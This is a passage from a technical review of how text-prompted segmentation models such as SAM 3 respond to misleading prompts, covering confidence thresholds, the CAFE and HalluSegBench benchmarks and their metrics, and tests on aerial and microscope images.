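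These rates assume that the object stays in the same place when the image is edited. Tests that replace the object use their own measures, such as ΔIoU and the Confusion Mask Score.

### What the threshold changes

All these measures except AP depend heavily on the confidence threshold. A threshold of 0.5 is a natural choice for a calibrated model, but calibration can vary with the kind of phrase. Wu and colleagues ran SAM 3 on images that contained the prompted concept and calculated how often it accepted each kind of phrase at 0.5. The median was 99% for names of objects, parts and materials, 91% for phrases about light, such as "shadow" and "mirror", 2% for "salient object" and "camouflaged object", and 0% for structures such as "edges". A low false-positive rate on an unusual phrase may therefore mean only that SAM 3 rarely accepts the phrase, even when the concept is present.

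With the presence score set to 1, which removes its influence, SAM 3 answered 90.5% of valid prompts in Wu and colleagues' seven tasks, up from 35.9%, but correctly returned nothing for only 22.4% of absent concepts, down from 99.6%. For their own retrained version of SAM 3, Wu and colleagues used validation images to choose a separate threshold for each phrase that maximised the average of the two success rates. This is practical for a short list of known phrases, but not for a system in which users can type anything.

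Older detectors have no presence score, so researchers usually calibrate their thresholds on a separate dataset. Carion and colleagues tried thresholds in steps of 0.1 and kept the one with the highest cgF1 on LVIS boxes, which was 0.3 for OWLv2. Liang and colleagues followed the same procedure in steps of 0.05 and got 0.2 for the same release of OWLv2. *ORIC* (2025), which tests object recognition in unlikely surroundings, uses 0.25 for OWLv2, based on a comparison of three thresholds on its own task.

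A threshold of 0.2 for OWLv2 isn't necessarily more lenient than 0.5 for SAM 3, because the two models' scores aren't on a common scale. The bigger problem is that a threshold chosen on one kind of false phrase may not suit another. If the absent categories in LVIS are mostly easy to reject, a low threshold finds more objects there and lets through few false masks. On misleading prompts, the same threshold could let through many false masks that a higher one would have rejected. Calibrating on a separate set of misleading prompts would make the comparison fairer, but the results would no longer show how the models perform on such prompts without that calibration.

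Plotting TPR against FPR at every threshold would show whether a model's errors come from a badly placed threshold or from failing to distinguish valid prompts from misleading ones. Model B's results are consistent with either explanation. If a higher threshold reduced its acceptance rates to 90% of valid prompts and 20% of misleading ones, its IL_MCC would rise from 0.18 to 0.70, well above Model A's. If the same threshold instead left the rates at 90% and 85%, its IL_MCC would fall to 0.08.

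The area under this curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen valid prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is chance level. Like AP, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether the threshold in use is good.

The score also depends on which false prompts the test includes. Wu and colleagues' retrained model had an AUROC of 0.994 when the images without the concept contained neither a salient nor a camouflaged object. When images contained only one of the two, a version of the model accepted a prompt naming the other 61–77% of the time, although whether an animal counts as "salient" is partly a labelling convention.

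Liang and colleagues' paired prompts allow a stricter comparison of the two phrases, by measuring the share of images in which the valid phrase scores higher than the misleading one. This would control for differences between images, some of which may produce high scores for any phrase. But their threshold analysis varies only the IoU cut-off and keeps SAM 3's confidence threshold at 0.5, so their false-positive rates show what a user would get at that setting, but not how many errors a different threshold could remove without losing valid masks.

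## Tests that keep the object and change its appearance, surroundings or material

If an edit leaves an object's outline unchanged, the mask that annotators drew for the original photograph still fits. *Benchmarking Segmentation Models with Mask-Preserved Attribute Editing* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses this to test eleven segmentation models on objects in unusual colours, patterns and materials. Yin and colleagues edited the photographs with a diffusion model, which builds up an image in steps while following a caption. The model mixes the caption's words into the image by cross-attention, as SAM 3 does, so "wooden" in "a wooden boat" can also alter the water. To prevent this, they added −∞ to the match score between the object's words and every position outside the object's mask, which gives those words no weight there.

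The models' mean IoU, averaged over object categories, was 86.2 out of 100 on photographs that the editor had processed without changing any attribute. New colours lowered it by 8–12 points and new patterns by 8–9. New materials lowered it more, by 19–20 points for wood, stone and metal and by 31 for paper. The test has no false prompts. The original name stays correct after every edit, so a model that no longer labels a paper boat "boat" has made an error.

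CAFE (Counterfactual Attribute Factuality Evaluation), which Liang and colleagues published in May 2026, contains 2,146 images, each with the original object's mask, a positive prompt and a misleading prompt.

### Building the test images

Liang and colleagues took photographs from three existing collections, COCO (1,239 of the final images), SA-Co/Gold (513) and LVIS (394). They gave Gemini 3, a Google model that accepts images, each photograph with one object picked out, along with worked examples of good and bad edits. Gemini 3 wrote an editing instruction, a short reason for it and the two prompts, or returned "None" if no edit of the requested kind would work. Nano Banana 2, an image-editing model, then applied the instruction.

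This produced 48,423 edited images, and people discarded more than 95% of them. Annotators first removed pictures with obvious flaws, then checked the quality of the edit and the plausibility of both prompts. Three reviewers then examined the remaining images and kept those that at least two of them considered reliably edited and clear in meaning. The checks covered only the images and phrases, so Liang and colleagues did not select for images that models got wrong.

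The final set has 1,669 different pairs of prompts, of which 1,447 occur only once, so a few common confusions can't dominate the scores. It contains three kinds of edit:

| Edit | Images | Example | Positive prompt | Misleading prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 1,111 | a suitcase with a giraffe's markings | "suitcase" | "giraffe" |
| Surroundings | 593 | a skateboarder in a snowy landscape | "skateboarder" | "snowboarder" |
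| Material | 442 | a dove turned into crystal | "amethyst crystal" | "living dove" |

A surface edit works like paint or a printed wrap. It has to cover the whole visible object, leave the material unchanged and use a pattern that people associate with something else. The instructions to Gemini 3 rule out a television showing an aquarium, because the fish are only a picture on the screen. They also rule out pairing a bench that has a wood-grain coating with the misleading prompt "wooden bench", because the prompt describes a kind of bench rather than a different object.

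When an edit changes the surroundings, the object's pixels must stay identical, including its shadows and reflections, and the new scene must be an unlikely place for it. One suggested edit puts a boat among desert dunes, with "sand sled" as the misleading prompt. A cat on a city street doesn't qualify because cats often appear there. Gemini 3 also had to avoid adding anything that could pass for the misleading object, such as a panda in the bamboo forest behind a polar bear.

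A material edit keeps the object's shape and replaces all of its material. The object's old name must no longer apply, so the instructions exclude an ice table and a marble toilet, which are still a table and a toilet. But many people would call a crystal dove "a dove", so Liang and colleagues add a qualifier to the misleading prompt. They use "living dove" for the crystal dove, "real airplane" for a cloud shaped like an airplane, and "functional bicycle" for a bronze bicycle.

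Material edits also reverse the roles of the two names. A suitcase with giraffe markings is still a suitcase, and the edit adds the cue for the false name. When a dove is turned to crystal, the name of the living bird becomes false, and the misleading cue is the outline, which the edit preserves. To do well, a model must therefore ignore changes to surface or surroundings but respond to changes of material. A model that identified every original object correctly and gave the same answers after the edits would be right about both prompts for the suitcase and the skateboarder, but wrong about both for the dove.

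### Results by kind of edit

Liang and colleagues tested SAM 3, two other single models that produce masks from text (YOLO-World and OpenSeeD), and two pipelines that pass a detector's boxes to a version of SAM. They also tested a possible remedy, an agent that inspects SAM 3's masks. The table gives each system's false-positive rate on the misleading prompts, in percent.

| | Surface | Surroundings | Material | All |
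|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 10.3 | 7.9 | 66.3 | 21.2 |
| YOLO-World | 18.7 | 70.5 | 89.6 | 47.6 |
| OpenSeeD | 1.1 | 4.7 | 63.3 | 14.9 |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 90.5 | 98.1 | 99.3 | 94.5 |
| OWLv2 + SAM | 7.0 | 25.5 | 62.7 | 23.6 |

Every system did worst on material edits. These make up about a fifth of the images but account for roughly 293 of SAM 3's 454 false acceptances. SAM 3's overall false acceptance rate of 21.2% therefore depends heavily on the mix of edits, and would be 28.2% if the three kinds counted equally. Sampling error could explain the 2.4-point difference between its rates on surface and surroundings edits.

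The other four systems accepted more misleading prompts after a change of surroundings than after a change of surface, and for YOLO-World the gap was more than 50 points. The surroundings may not be the only reason, because the misleading phrases also differ in how similar they are to the real object. A giraffe is very different from a suitcase, but a snowboarder and a skateboarder are both people on boards. A model that only roughly matches phrases to objects might accept "snowboarder" even without any snow in the image.

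A model can also achieve a low false-positive rate by rejecting nearly every prompt, so the table below adds IL_MCC for recognition and pmF1 for localisation on valid prompts.

| | IL_MCC: surface | Surroundings | Material | pmF1: surface | Surroundings | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 0.777 | 0.857 | −0.241 | 68.3 | 71.7 | 43.8 |
| YOLO-World | 0.761 | 0.362 | −0.296 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 19.8 |
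| OpenSeeD | 0.627 | 0.622 | −0.613 | 46.1 | 47.9 | 6.6 |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 0.217 | 0.097 | 0.058 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 60.8 |
| OWLv2 + SAM | 0.845 | 0.702 | −0.313 | 51.1 | 58.4 | 25.6 |

OpenSeeD has the lowest false-positive rate but only the fourth-best overall IL_MCC, 0.365, because it also rejects many valid prompts. Grounded SAM 2 instead accepts many invalid prompts. Its false-positive rate is 73 points higher than SAM 3's, although its overall pmF1 is only about five points lower (60.3 versus 65.4).

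Some of Grounded SAM 2's errors may come from the set-up. In CAFE, its detector receives one phrase at a time, although it works better with many. The confidence threshold of 0.2, which was calibrated on LVIS, may also be too low for such misleading phrases.

Liang and colleagues attribute SAM 3's resistance to misleading surfaces and surroundings to its presence score, but they didn't test SAM 3 without the score. Their explanation is a reasonable guess for surroundings, where SAM 3 has a clear lead. On surface edits, however, OWLv2 with SAM did better than SAM 3 without using a presence score.

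### Worse than chance on materials

On material edits, four of the five systems have a negative IL_MCC, because they accepted misleading prompts more often than valid ones.

The false-positive rate and IL_MCC together determine how many valid prompts a model accepted. CAFE has one valid and one misleading prompt per image, so for SAM 3 on material edits, with TPR as the share of valid prompts accepted,

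(TPR − 0.663) / √((TPR + 0.663)(1.337 − TPR)) = −0.241.

The square root is very close to 1, so TPR is roughly 0.663 − 0.241 = 0.422. Solving the equation exactly gives 0.423. By this arithmetic, SAM 3 accepted about 42% of the valid material prompts and 66% of the misleading ones. The same calculation gives the following percentages of valid prompts accepted:

| | Surface | Surroundings | Material |
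|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 88 | 94 | 42 |
| YOLO-World | 94 | 97 | 65 |
| OpenSeeD | 58 | 64 | 5 |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| OWLv2 + SAM | 92 | 94 | 31 |

On material edits, SAM 3 made the right yes-or-no decision for 42% of the valid prompts and 34% of the misleading ones. Across all prompts, it was right 38% of the time and OpenSeeD 21%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A model whose answers were unrelated to the correct ones would score around 0, so a clearly negative score suggests a consistent rule that gives the wrong answer. That rule probably uses the outline, which the edited object still shares with the original. But SAM 3 doesn't rely on outline alone. A model that ignored every edit would have an IL_MCC of −1 on materials, and SAM 3's score is much closer to 0.

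Yin and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Average IoU was still 67 for objects changed to wood or stone and 55 for paper ones, so their models often kept the original label, although they lost more accuracy from a change of material than from a change of colour or pattern. Yin and colleagues count keeping the label as success, while CAFE asks about a "living" or "functional" version of the object and counts it as failure if the model accepts that description.

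The 42% figure may also have a cause unrelated to the edits. Wu and colleagues compared 18 pairs of prompts, each a plain noun and a descriptive phrase for the same thing, and SAM 3 accepted the noun more often in every pair. "Amethyst crystal" and "granite sculpture" might therefore be hard prompts even for unedited photographs of those objects. The same tendency should make SAM 3 less likely to accept "living dove" or "functional bicycle", which makes the 66% more striking.

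The wording of a false prompt can also affect the result. In one CAFE image, a desktop computer stands in a medical setting and the misleading prompt is "ECG monitor". SAM 3 outlined the computer for that prompt but returned no mask for "patient monitor".

SAM 3's pmF1 falls from 71.7 on surroundings edits to 43.8 on material edits, which looks like a loss of mask quality. It is probably almost entirely a result of rejected prompts. Suppose each image has one target and each accepted prompt yields one mask. For every 100 material images, SAM 3 then returns about 42 masks, and

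F1 = 2TP / (masks returned + true objects)

gives TP = 0.438 × (42 + 100) / 2, or about 31 correct masks, averaged over the IoU cut-offs. That is 74% of the masks returned. The same estimate gives 73% for surface edits and 74% for surroundings, so when SAM 3 accepts a valid name, its outline is about as good whatever the edit. OWLv2 with SAM shows a similar pattern. YOLO-World doesn't: the estimated share of correct masks drops from 53% on surface edits to 25% on material ones, so its localisation suffered as well.

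On 37.8% of the material images, SAM 3 missed the object under its new name and marked it under the old one. It rejected 57.7% of the valid prompts and put an accepted mask on the object for 65.6% of the misleading ones, so two unrelated errors would occur together on 37.9% of the images. The 37.8% therefore doesn't show that the model has swapped the two concepts. If both errors arose because some crystal doves looked more alive than others, they should occur together more often. Their apparent independence is weak evidence that they have different causes, and that unfamiliar phrases caused some of the rejections.

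### Where the false masks fall

In CAFE, a false mask usually lands on the object that Liang and colleagues edited. The table splits each system's overall false-positive rate using their IoU cut-off of 0.3. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| | Misleading prompts accepted (%) | Accepted, with the mask on the edited object (%) | Share of false masks on the edited object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
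| SAM 3 | 21.2 | 20.5 | 97 |
| YOLO-World | 47.6 | 38.9 | 82 |
| OpenSeeD | 14.9 | 14.1 | 95 |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 94.5 | 83.4 | 88 |
| OWLv2 + SAM | 23.6 | 20.1 | 85 |

In Liang and colleagues' results, most false positives fall on the edited object, including those from YOLO-World and Grounded SAM 2, which they describe as exceptions. More than four-fifths of both systems' false masks are on the edited object, and Grounded SAM 2's share is higher than that of OWLv2 with SAM, which they don't list as an exception. They may have meant absolute rates, because YOLO-World and Grounded SAM 2 placed a false mask elsewhere for 8.7% and 11.1% of misleading prompts, compared with 3.4% or less for the other systems.

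For every system and every kind of edit, most false masks fell on the edited object. The share was lowest for surface edits, where about a third of the false masks from YOLO-World and from OWLv2 with SAM missed it.

Raising the cut-off to 0.7 barely changes SAM 3's result, so most of its false masks also fit the object closely. Liang and colleagues ran this check only on SAM 3, so some of the other systems' masks may be looser.

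*TAG* reports the same pattern outside CAFE, after applying SAM 3 directly to standard segmentation tasks. In most errors, SAM 3 either confused a whole object with a competing category or missed it. Few errors were the ragged edges and stray pixels typical of older models. Replacing SAM 3's categories with the correct ones while keeping its masks improved the results.

One of CAFE's surface edits covers a toy bird in tiger stripes in a photograph of several toy animals. When prompted with "toy tiger", SAM 3 outlines the bird, although its beak and wings are still there. None of the other toys is a tiger, so a real match elsewhere in the photograph can't explain the mistake.

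CAFE deliberately limits each picture to one edited target. Liang and colleagues say they have not tested harder scenes with crowds of edited objects, or with an edited object beside an unedited one of the same or a related kind. A live dove next to a crystal one would be particularly hard for SAM 3, because the presence score cannot prevent a mask on the wrong object when the named concept really is in the picture.

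### Similar tests from later in 2026

In *ENEAS*, del Pino, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) filmed visitors standing among lifelike religious statues in a church, and prompted SAM 3 with "person" on the unedited footage. SAM 3 found 83.7% of the visitors, but only 11.1% of its masks were on a living person. Florence-2, a model that proposes boxes from text, did no better on its own, with a precision of 10.5%.

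The low precision partly reflects how many statues there were, so it isn't comparable with a false-positive rate from CAFE. The evidence comes from a single recording that del Pino and colleagues annotated themselves to test their own system. "Person" is also a looser phrase than CAFE's "living human" or "real person", since someone could reasonably use it for a statue. Still, the recording shows that SAM 3 masks statues as people in ordinary footage, so image editing alone is unlikely to explain the errors on CAFE's material edits.

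In *SABRE*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer questions about images instead of drawing masks. Their material edits are more like Yin and colleagues' than CAFE's, because the object keeps its name. For example, a ceramic mug edited to be furry is still a mug. They asked each model whether the mug was ceramic and whether it was furry, about both the original image and the edited one. A model passed a case only if all four answers were right. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6, passed 28–52% of the 100 cases.

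A second set of 100 cases keeps the scene, which CAFE changes, and replaces an object in it. For example, a toaster replaces a microscope in a laboratory. The six models passed 0–10% of these cases, while random yes-or-no answers would pass about 6%. The scores are low partly because Lan and colleagues ran every candidate question through Gemini 3.5 Flash and discarded those it answered correctly. The results show that current models can miss a plainly visible change of object or material, but they don't measure how often this would happen on questions that weren't selected for difficulty.

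In *CASE* (2026), the prompt is a set of example pictures with boxes around what the model should include and what it should exclude. SAM 3 doesn't consistently treat an exclusion box as ruling out a concept. In some of the failures *CASE* describes, a model follows the object's category more than the attribute the examples specify. Awkward wording can't be the cause, because the prompt contains no phrase. This looks like the same preference for category over other properties that CAFE's material edits expose.

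CAFE's published scores cover SAM 3 but not its successor, SAM 3.1. Wu and colleagues ran both versions on 15 sets of images that contained the prompted concept, and the rates at which the two accepted the prompts had a rank correlation of 0.99. SAM 3.1 may therefore reject valid but unusual phrases just as often as SAM 3. Those images can't show whether it is better at rejecting misleading phrases.

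## Tests that replace the object or name something absent

CAFE's images still contain the original object, whether repainted, moved or remade in another material. Other tests swap the object for a different one, or leave the photograph unchanged and name something it doesn't show. These tests developed from research on referring expressions, phrases such as "red cup on the left" that single out one object in a picture.

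### Scrambled sentences and false ones

Models could do well on referring expressions without using the whole sentence. *Visual Referring Expression Recognition* (2018) trained and tested two models on expressions with the words in random order. On RefCOCOg, a large test set with long and varied expressions, scrambling lowered accuracy only a little. The models could apparently match a few words to an object without using the sentence's structure.

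People often don't need the word order either. In *Words aren't enough, their order matters* (2020), five crowd workers saw each picture with a scrambled expression and chose the box they thought the expression described. For 83.7% of the test expressions, at least three of the five chose correctly, so a model can ignore word order on most of RefCOCOg without losing accuracy. On Ref-Adv, a harder set in which word order matters, existing models scored 12–23% lower.

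All of these expressions described something in the picture, so the models never had to reject one. Later datasets, including GRES, R-RefCOCO and FP-RefCOCO (FP stands for "false premise"), added expressions that match nothing in the picture.

*Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning* (Li, Juvekar and colleagues, 2025) reports FP-RefCOCO scores for LISA, Seg-Zero and VisionReasoner, three models that use a language model to interpret the prompt. All three correctly judged whether the described object was present about 51.4% of the time. On FP-RefCOCOg, which has longer expressions, all three scored exactly 51.25%. Three different models are unlikely to tie by chance, so each model probably accepted every expression, which would make 51.25% the share of expressions that were true. SESAME, a model trained on false expressions, scored 81.8%.

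Li and colleagues object that the false expressions in such datasets are often implausible for the picture and therefore fairly easy to reject. In their own results, models without special training don't seem to reject even the easy ones. But the objection does apply to a model like SESAME, which could learn to reject any expression that doesn't suit the scene without checking whether the object is there.

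### Replacing the object

To make the false prompt plausible, Li and colleagues change the picture. In HalluSegBench, their test set, each photograph has an edited copy in which a similar object takes the original's place. They query both pictures with both names:

| | "Front zebra" | "Front cow" |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph, with a zebra in front | mask | no mask |
| Edited copy, with a cow in its place | no mask | mask |

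The first version of HalluSegBench, from June 2025, had 1,340 pairs of pictures. The revised version, in the Findings of the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, has 3,673 pairs and covers 816 kinds of object. Of these, 1,934 are for training, 1,340 are for testing with referring expressions, and 399 are for testing with questions such as "Where in the picture would be suitable for storing wine?", which describe an object without naming it.

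A model that accepts images chose each replacement. It was told to pick a common object of similar size and shape that would be reasonable in that spot and wasn't already in the picture. The original description also couldn't fit the new object, so a "glass" couldn't be replaced with another kind of glass. GPT-4o then edited the image. Elephants often became giraffes, and bowls became teapots. Grounded SAM drew the mask of each new object, and people discarded pairs with visible flaws or bad masks.

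### Measuring the confusion

The first measure, ΔIoU, compares a model's mask for the right name with its mask for a false one. Write IoU(picture, name) for the overlap between the model's mask and the object in question, which is the zebra in the original photograph and the cow in the edited copy. Then

textual ΔIoU = IoU(original, "front zebra") − IoU(original, "front cow")

visual ΔIoU = IoU(original, "front zebra") − IoU(edited, "front zebra").

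A high value is good in both cases because it means the model marked the zebra well and did not draw a similar mask on the object when given the false name.

The second measure, the Confusion Mask Score (CMS), looks only at the false mask. Let M be the area of the object, C the part of the false mask that covers it, and N the part that lies elsewhere. With the weight of 3 that Li and colleagues use for pixels on the object,

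CMS = (3C + N) / 3M.

An empty mask scores 0 and a mask that exactly covers the object scores 1. Suppose the zebra and the cow each occupy 10,000 pixels and a model returns these masks:

| Picture and prompt | Pixels on the object | Pixels elsewhere | IoU | CMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, "front zebra" | 9,000 | 500 | 0.86 | – |
| Zebra, "front cow" | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Cow, "front zebra" | 8,000 | 1,500 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

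The textual ΔIoU is 0.86 − 0.18 = 0.68 and the visual ΔIoU is 0.86 − 0.70 = 0.16. The last CMS is (3 × 8,000 + 1,500) / 30,000 = 0.85, or 3.6 times the one above it. The first version of the paper also reported a ratio of the two confusion scores, called CCMS, which the revised version omits. The ratio doesn't show how bad either score is, since a model with 0.9 on both tests gets the same ratio as one with 0.1 on both.

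Neither measure works well alone. A model that never returns a mask has a perfect CMS of 0 and a ΔIoU of 0, the same ΔIoU as a model that returns the same mask for every name. Li and colleagues plotted ΔIoU for individual pictures and found one cluster near 1 and a larger one near 0. They describe the larger cluster as persistent false masks, but it may include pictures where the model missed the original object and then correctly returned nothing.

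ΔIoU also leaves out false masks that land away from the object, while CMS can give them too much weight. If an object fills a tenth of the picture and the model marks the whole picture, the CMS is (3 × 10 + 90) / 30 = 4, the same as the combined score of four false masks that fit perfectly. An average CMS of 0.73 therefore doesn't mean that the model drew a false mask on 73% of the pictures.

### Results

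The table gives the scores for referring expressions. "7B" and "13B" mean 7 billion and 13 billion weights. SAM 3 is not among the models.

| | ΔIoU, name changed | ΔIoU, picture changed | CMS, name changed | CMS, picture changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-7B | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| LISA-13B | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| PixelLM-7B | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| PixelLM-13B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
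| GLaMM-7B | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Seg-Zero | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| VisionReasoner | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| SESAME-7B | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

LISA-7B's scores are the same as in the June 2025 version and most clearly support Li and colleagues' main conclusion, that models make more errors when the picture changes than when the name does. Both ΔIoU values use the same mask of the original object, so their difference depends only on the false masks. On average, LISA-7B's false masks overlapped the object by 0.45 − 0.28 = 0.17 more when the picture was edited than when the name was changed.

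The other models don't all follow this pattern. By ΔIoU, four of the eight did worse when the picture changed, PixelLM-13B did equally well on both tests, and PixelLM-7B, Seg-Zero and VisionReasoner did better. On the questions that describe an object without naming it, GLaMM, Seg-Zero and VisionReasoner did better when the picture changed.

Averaged over all pictures and models, including the one Li and colleagues trained, ΔIoU was 0.417 when the name changed and 0.398 when the picture changed. The supplement to *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning* gives each average a margin of error of 0.007. That is probably too narrow, because it is about what one would get by treating nine models' answers to the same picture as independent observations.

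CMS supports the conclusion better. Seven of the eight models had a higher CMS for the edited pictures on referring expressions, and all eight did on the questions. Where the two measures disagree, the model must be drawing different kinds of false masks in the two pictures. For example, PixelLM-7B's false masks overlapped the object about equally well in both pictures, yet its CMS rose from 0.47 to 0.73. Its masks in the edited pictures probably spread further beyond the new object or marked something else.

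Li and colleagues also suggest that models that write out their reasoning before locating an object are more prone to false masks. VisionReasoner's score of 0.82 fits this claim, but Seg-Zero, which also reasons in steps, scored about the same as the PixelLM models on referring expressions when the name changed. The evidence is stronger on the questions, where Seg-Zero scored 0.66 and VisionReasoner 0.73 on the same test, and no other model exceeded 0.50.

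### Are the errors "vision-driven"?

Li and colleagues call the errors on original photographs "language-driven" and those on edited pictures "vision-driven". The terms describe whether the prompt or the picture was changed, not necessarily what went wrong inside the model. A model processes each pair of picture and prompt separately, so it can't compare the edited picture with the original. Asking for a cow in a photograph of a zebra is the same kind of task as asking for a zebra in a picture of a cow. If a model does worse on the second, the cause must be a difference between the pictures or between the phrases.

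The outline is one possible explanation. GPT-4o had instructions to keep the "size, position, and shape" of the region it was changing, so a cow drawn in place of a zebra may still have a zebra's outline, just as a crystal dove in CAFE has the outline of a living one. In the original photograph, the zebra's outline gives the model no similar reason to match it to the word "cow".

The surroundings also favour the original name, because the edit replaces the zebra but leaves the place where it was photographed unchanged. Li and colleagues prefer this explanation, which they call "contextual priors", meaning that the model tends to predict the object that usually goes with the scene. The results are compatible with it, but HalluSegBench doesn't vary the scene and the outline separately, so it can't show which of them misled the model.

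An imperfect edit could have the same effect. If a few stripes remain, the picture partly supports "zebra", and the model may not recognise a badly drawn cow. The two-by-two design includes a check on this, which is to give the model the prompt "front cow" with the edited picture, but neither ΔIoU nor CMS uses the result. Another check, similar to Yin and colleagues' control, would be to have GPT-4o redraw the zebra as a zebra.

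A more basic problem is that the original phrase may still fit an object in the edited image. Referring expressions often pick out one of several similar objects, and GPT-4o was instructed to change only one of them. If two zebras stand one behind the other and the edit turns the nearer one into a cow, the phrase "front zebra" now fits the remaining one, and a model that marks it has arguably answered correctly. The opposite test avoids this problem because the replacement had to be something absent from the original photograph.

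A mask on the remaining zebra would raise CMS and leave ΔIoU unchanged, as in PixelLM-7B's results. Li and colleagues don't report how many of their pictures contain a second match, so this explanation is a guess.

The results by object size are consistent with these doubts. LISA-7B's CMS rose from 0.29 to 0.99 for small objects when the picture changed, but only from 0.33 to 0.60 for large ones. The rise was also greater for small objects in PixelLM, GLaMM, SESAME and the larger LISA. Small objects may come in groups more often, which would leave more second matches. They also give an image editor fewer pixels to work with. But small objects are generally harder to recognise, so the pattern could also reflect a real weakness in the models.

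A fairer comparison would use the same object and phrase throughout. Researchers could give a model the phrase "front zebra" with images in which GPT-4o drew a cow over a zebra, and with ordinary photographs of cows. If the model accepted the phrase only for the drawn cows, the cause would be the editing or the surroundings and outline left from the zebra. If it accepted the phrase equally often for both, it would be poor at telling cows from zebras.

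### Aerial photographs

Unedited pictures from specialist fields avoid the problem of editing traces. When Dabaja and Celik prompted SAM 3 with "basketball court", it masked the tennis courts in an aerial photograph. When they prompted it with "ground track field" in another, it masked the grass of a baseball outfield. From above, the two kinds of court have similar rectangular outlines, and the outfield is the same colour as the grass inside a running track. Dabaja and Celik chose these pictures by hand and did not count how often such errors occurred.

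Dabaja and Celik's scores give an indirect estimate of how much masks for absent objects lower SAM 3's precision. On iSAID, a set of aerial photographs with 15 categories, the model's average precision for basketball courts was 0.6 out of 100 at an IoU cut-off of 0.5. It rose to 3.3 when they discarded the model's basketball-court masks on every picture without a court. The same correction raised the average over all categories from 22.7 to 24.2. They conclude that SAM 3's main problem with aerial photographs is failing to detect objects that are present, rather than detecting ones that are absent.

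That is probably right, but because average precision ignores the confidence threshold, the small improvement doesn't show that users would see few false masks.

SAM 3 localises objects much better than these scores indicate. Dabaja and Celik also prompted it without words, by drawing a box around one true example in the picture. Average precision was 70.0 for basketball courts and 76.5 for baseball diamonds, compared with 0 for the words "baseball diamond". The box prompt has an advantage in this comparison, because its score includes the object inside the box and covers only pictures that contain the category. Even so, SAM 3 couldn't have scored 76.5 if it were unable to trace the outline of a baseball diamond. It fails with the phrase because it doesn't connect those words with the view from above.

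Adding the right word to a box can make the result worse. On DIOR, another set of aerial photographs, average precision for baseball fields over the usual range of IoU cut-offs fell from 78.3 with the box alone to 63.1 with the box and the name. On iSAID, adding the name raised the score for football fields from 46.4 to 63.9. On average, the name lowered the score by 1.5 points on DIOR and raised it by 3.3 on iSAID, and Dabaja and Celik don't claim to know why the two differ.

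They also tested the presence score by itself. For each of 10,000 aerial photographs, they compared SAM 3's presence scores for 30 kinds of scene and took the highest-scoring kind as its answer. The answer was right for 37.3% of the photographs, but for none of the 240 churches or 300 schools. CLIP was right for 57–69% of the photographs, depending on its version.

For farmland, the presence score was right 77.0% of the time and the best query score only 10.0%. For rivers, the best query score was right 87.1% of the time and the presence score 44.2%. This fits the different roles of the two scores. But Chen and colleagues found that SAM 3's mask values for different phrases aren't on a common scale, which is a reason for caution. A photograph of a church may score highest for "parking lot" and still score too low for SAM 3 to accept the phrase.

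In images taken from above, prompts that describe a target's appearance seem to work better than its ordinary name. Blushtein-Livnon, Rafaeli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Textual Prompting with Lightweight Fine-Tuning*, tried ten phrases for each kind of target on 50 labelled images and kept the best, which was "rectangular structure" for houses and "dark circular void in soil" for sinkholes. Abstract phrases such as "soil depressions" and phrases that suit a view from the ground, such as "standing dead tree", tended to do worse.

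The winning phrases also describe many other things. With "rectangular structure", SAM 3 marked 93.9% of the house area, and 73.2% of what it marked was correct. With "dark circular void in soil", it marked 58.4% of the sinkhole area, but only 9.5% of what it marked was sinkhole. False masks were therefore a serious problem for sinkholes, unlike in Dabaja and Celik's averages. For dead trees, SAM 3 found nothing on the main test images before further training, even with the winning phrase, "silvery dead crown aerial view".

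### Microscope images

Archit and Pape (2026), in *Revisiting foundation models for cell instance segmentation*, compared biological names with descriptions of shape on four sets of microscope images. They scored correct masks as a share of all correct, false and missed masks, averaged over IoU cut-offs from 0.50 to 0.95. The table gives SAM 3's score for each phrase in the singular, with the score for the plural in brackets. A dash means they did not test the phrase on that set.

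| Image set and target | "Cell" | "Nucleus" | "Irregular shape" | "Bright spot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIVECell, cells | 0.33 (0.31) | – | 0.28 (0.12) | 0 (0) |
| CellPose, cells | 0.30 (0.23) | – | 0.30 (0.25) | 0 (0.03) |
| DSB, nuclei | 0.37 (0.39) | 0 (0.09) | 0.49 (0.43) | 0.47 (0.51) |
| PanNuke, nuclei | 0.34 (0.16) | 0 (0) | 0.38 (0.32) | 0 (0) |

Archit and Pape say that shape descriptions do substantially better than the correct term "cell" in several cases. The clear gains are on the two datasets where the target is the nucleus, for which "cell" isn't quite the correct term. A model that followed the prompt and outlined the whole cell would still get a low score. On the two datasets where the target is the cell, "cell" does better than the shape descriptions on one and almost exactly matches "irregular shape" on the other.

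When prompted with "nucleus", SAM 3 found almost nothing in either set, although it could outline many of the same nuclei as irregular shapes or bright spots. As with the baseball diamonds, it could localise the objects but did not connect them with their name. These tests contain no false prompts, so they don't show whether SAM 3 would apply "nucleus" to something else.

The results also don't show that SAM 3 relies on shape when the prompt is a biological name. "Irregular shape" describes a shape, so a good score may only mean that SAM 3 segmented what the prompt described. Small changes in wording also affect the score as much as switching between a biological name and a shape description. On DSB, the score was 0.10 for "blob" and 0.42 for "blobs". On PanNuke, changing "cell" to "cells" cut the score by more than half.

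## Whether these errors are shortcuts or disagreements about words

If wording alone can change a model's answer this much, a false mask may reflect how the model interprets a phrase as well as which cue it follows. Liang and colleagues describe the errors on CAFE as "shortcut-driven mask retrieval". That description rests on an argument with three premises:

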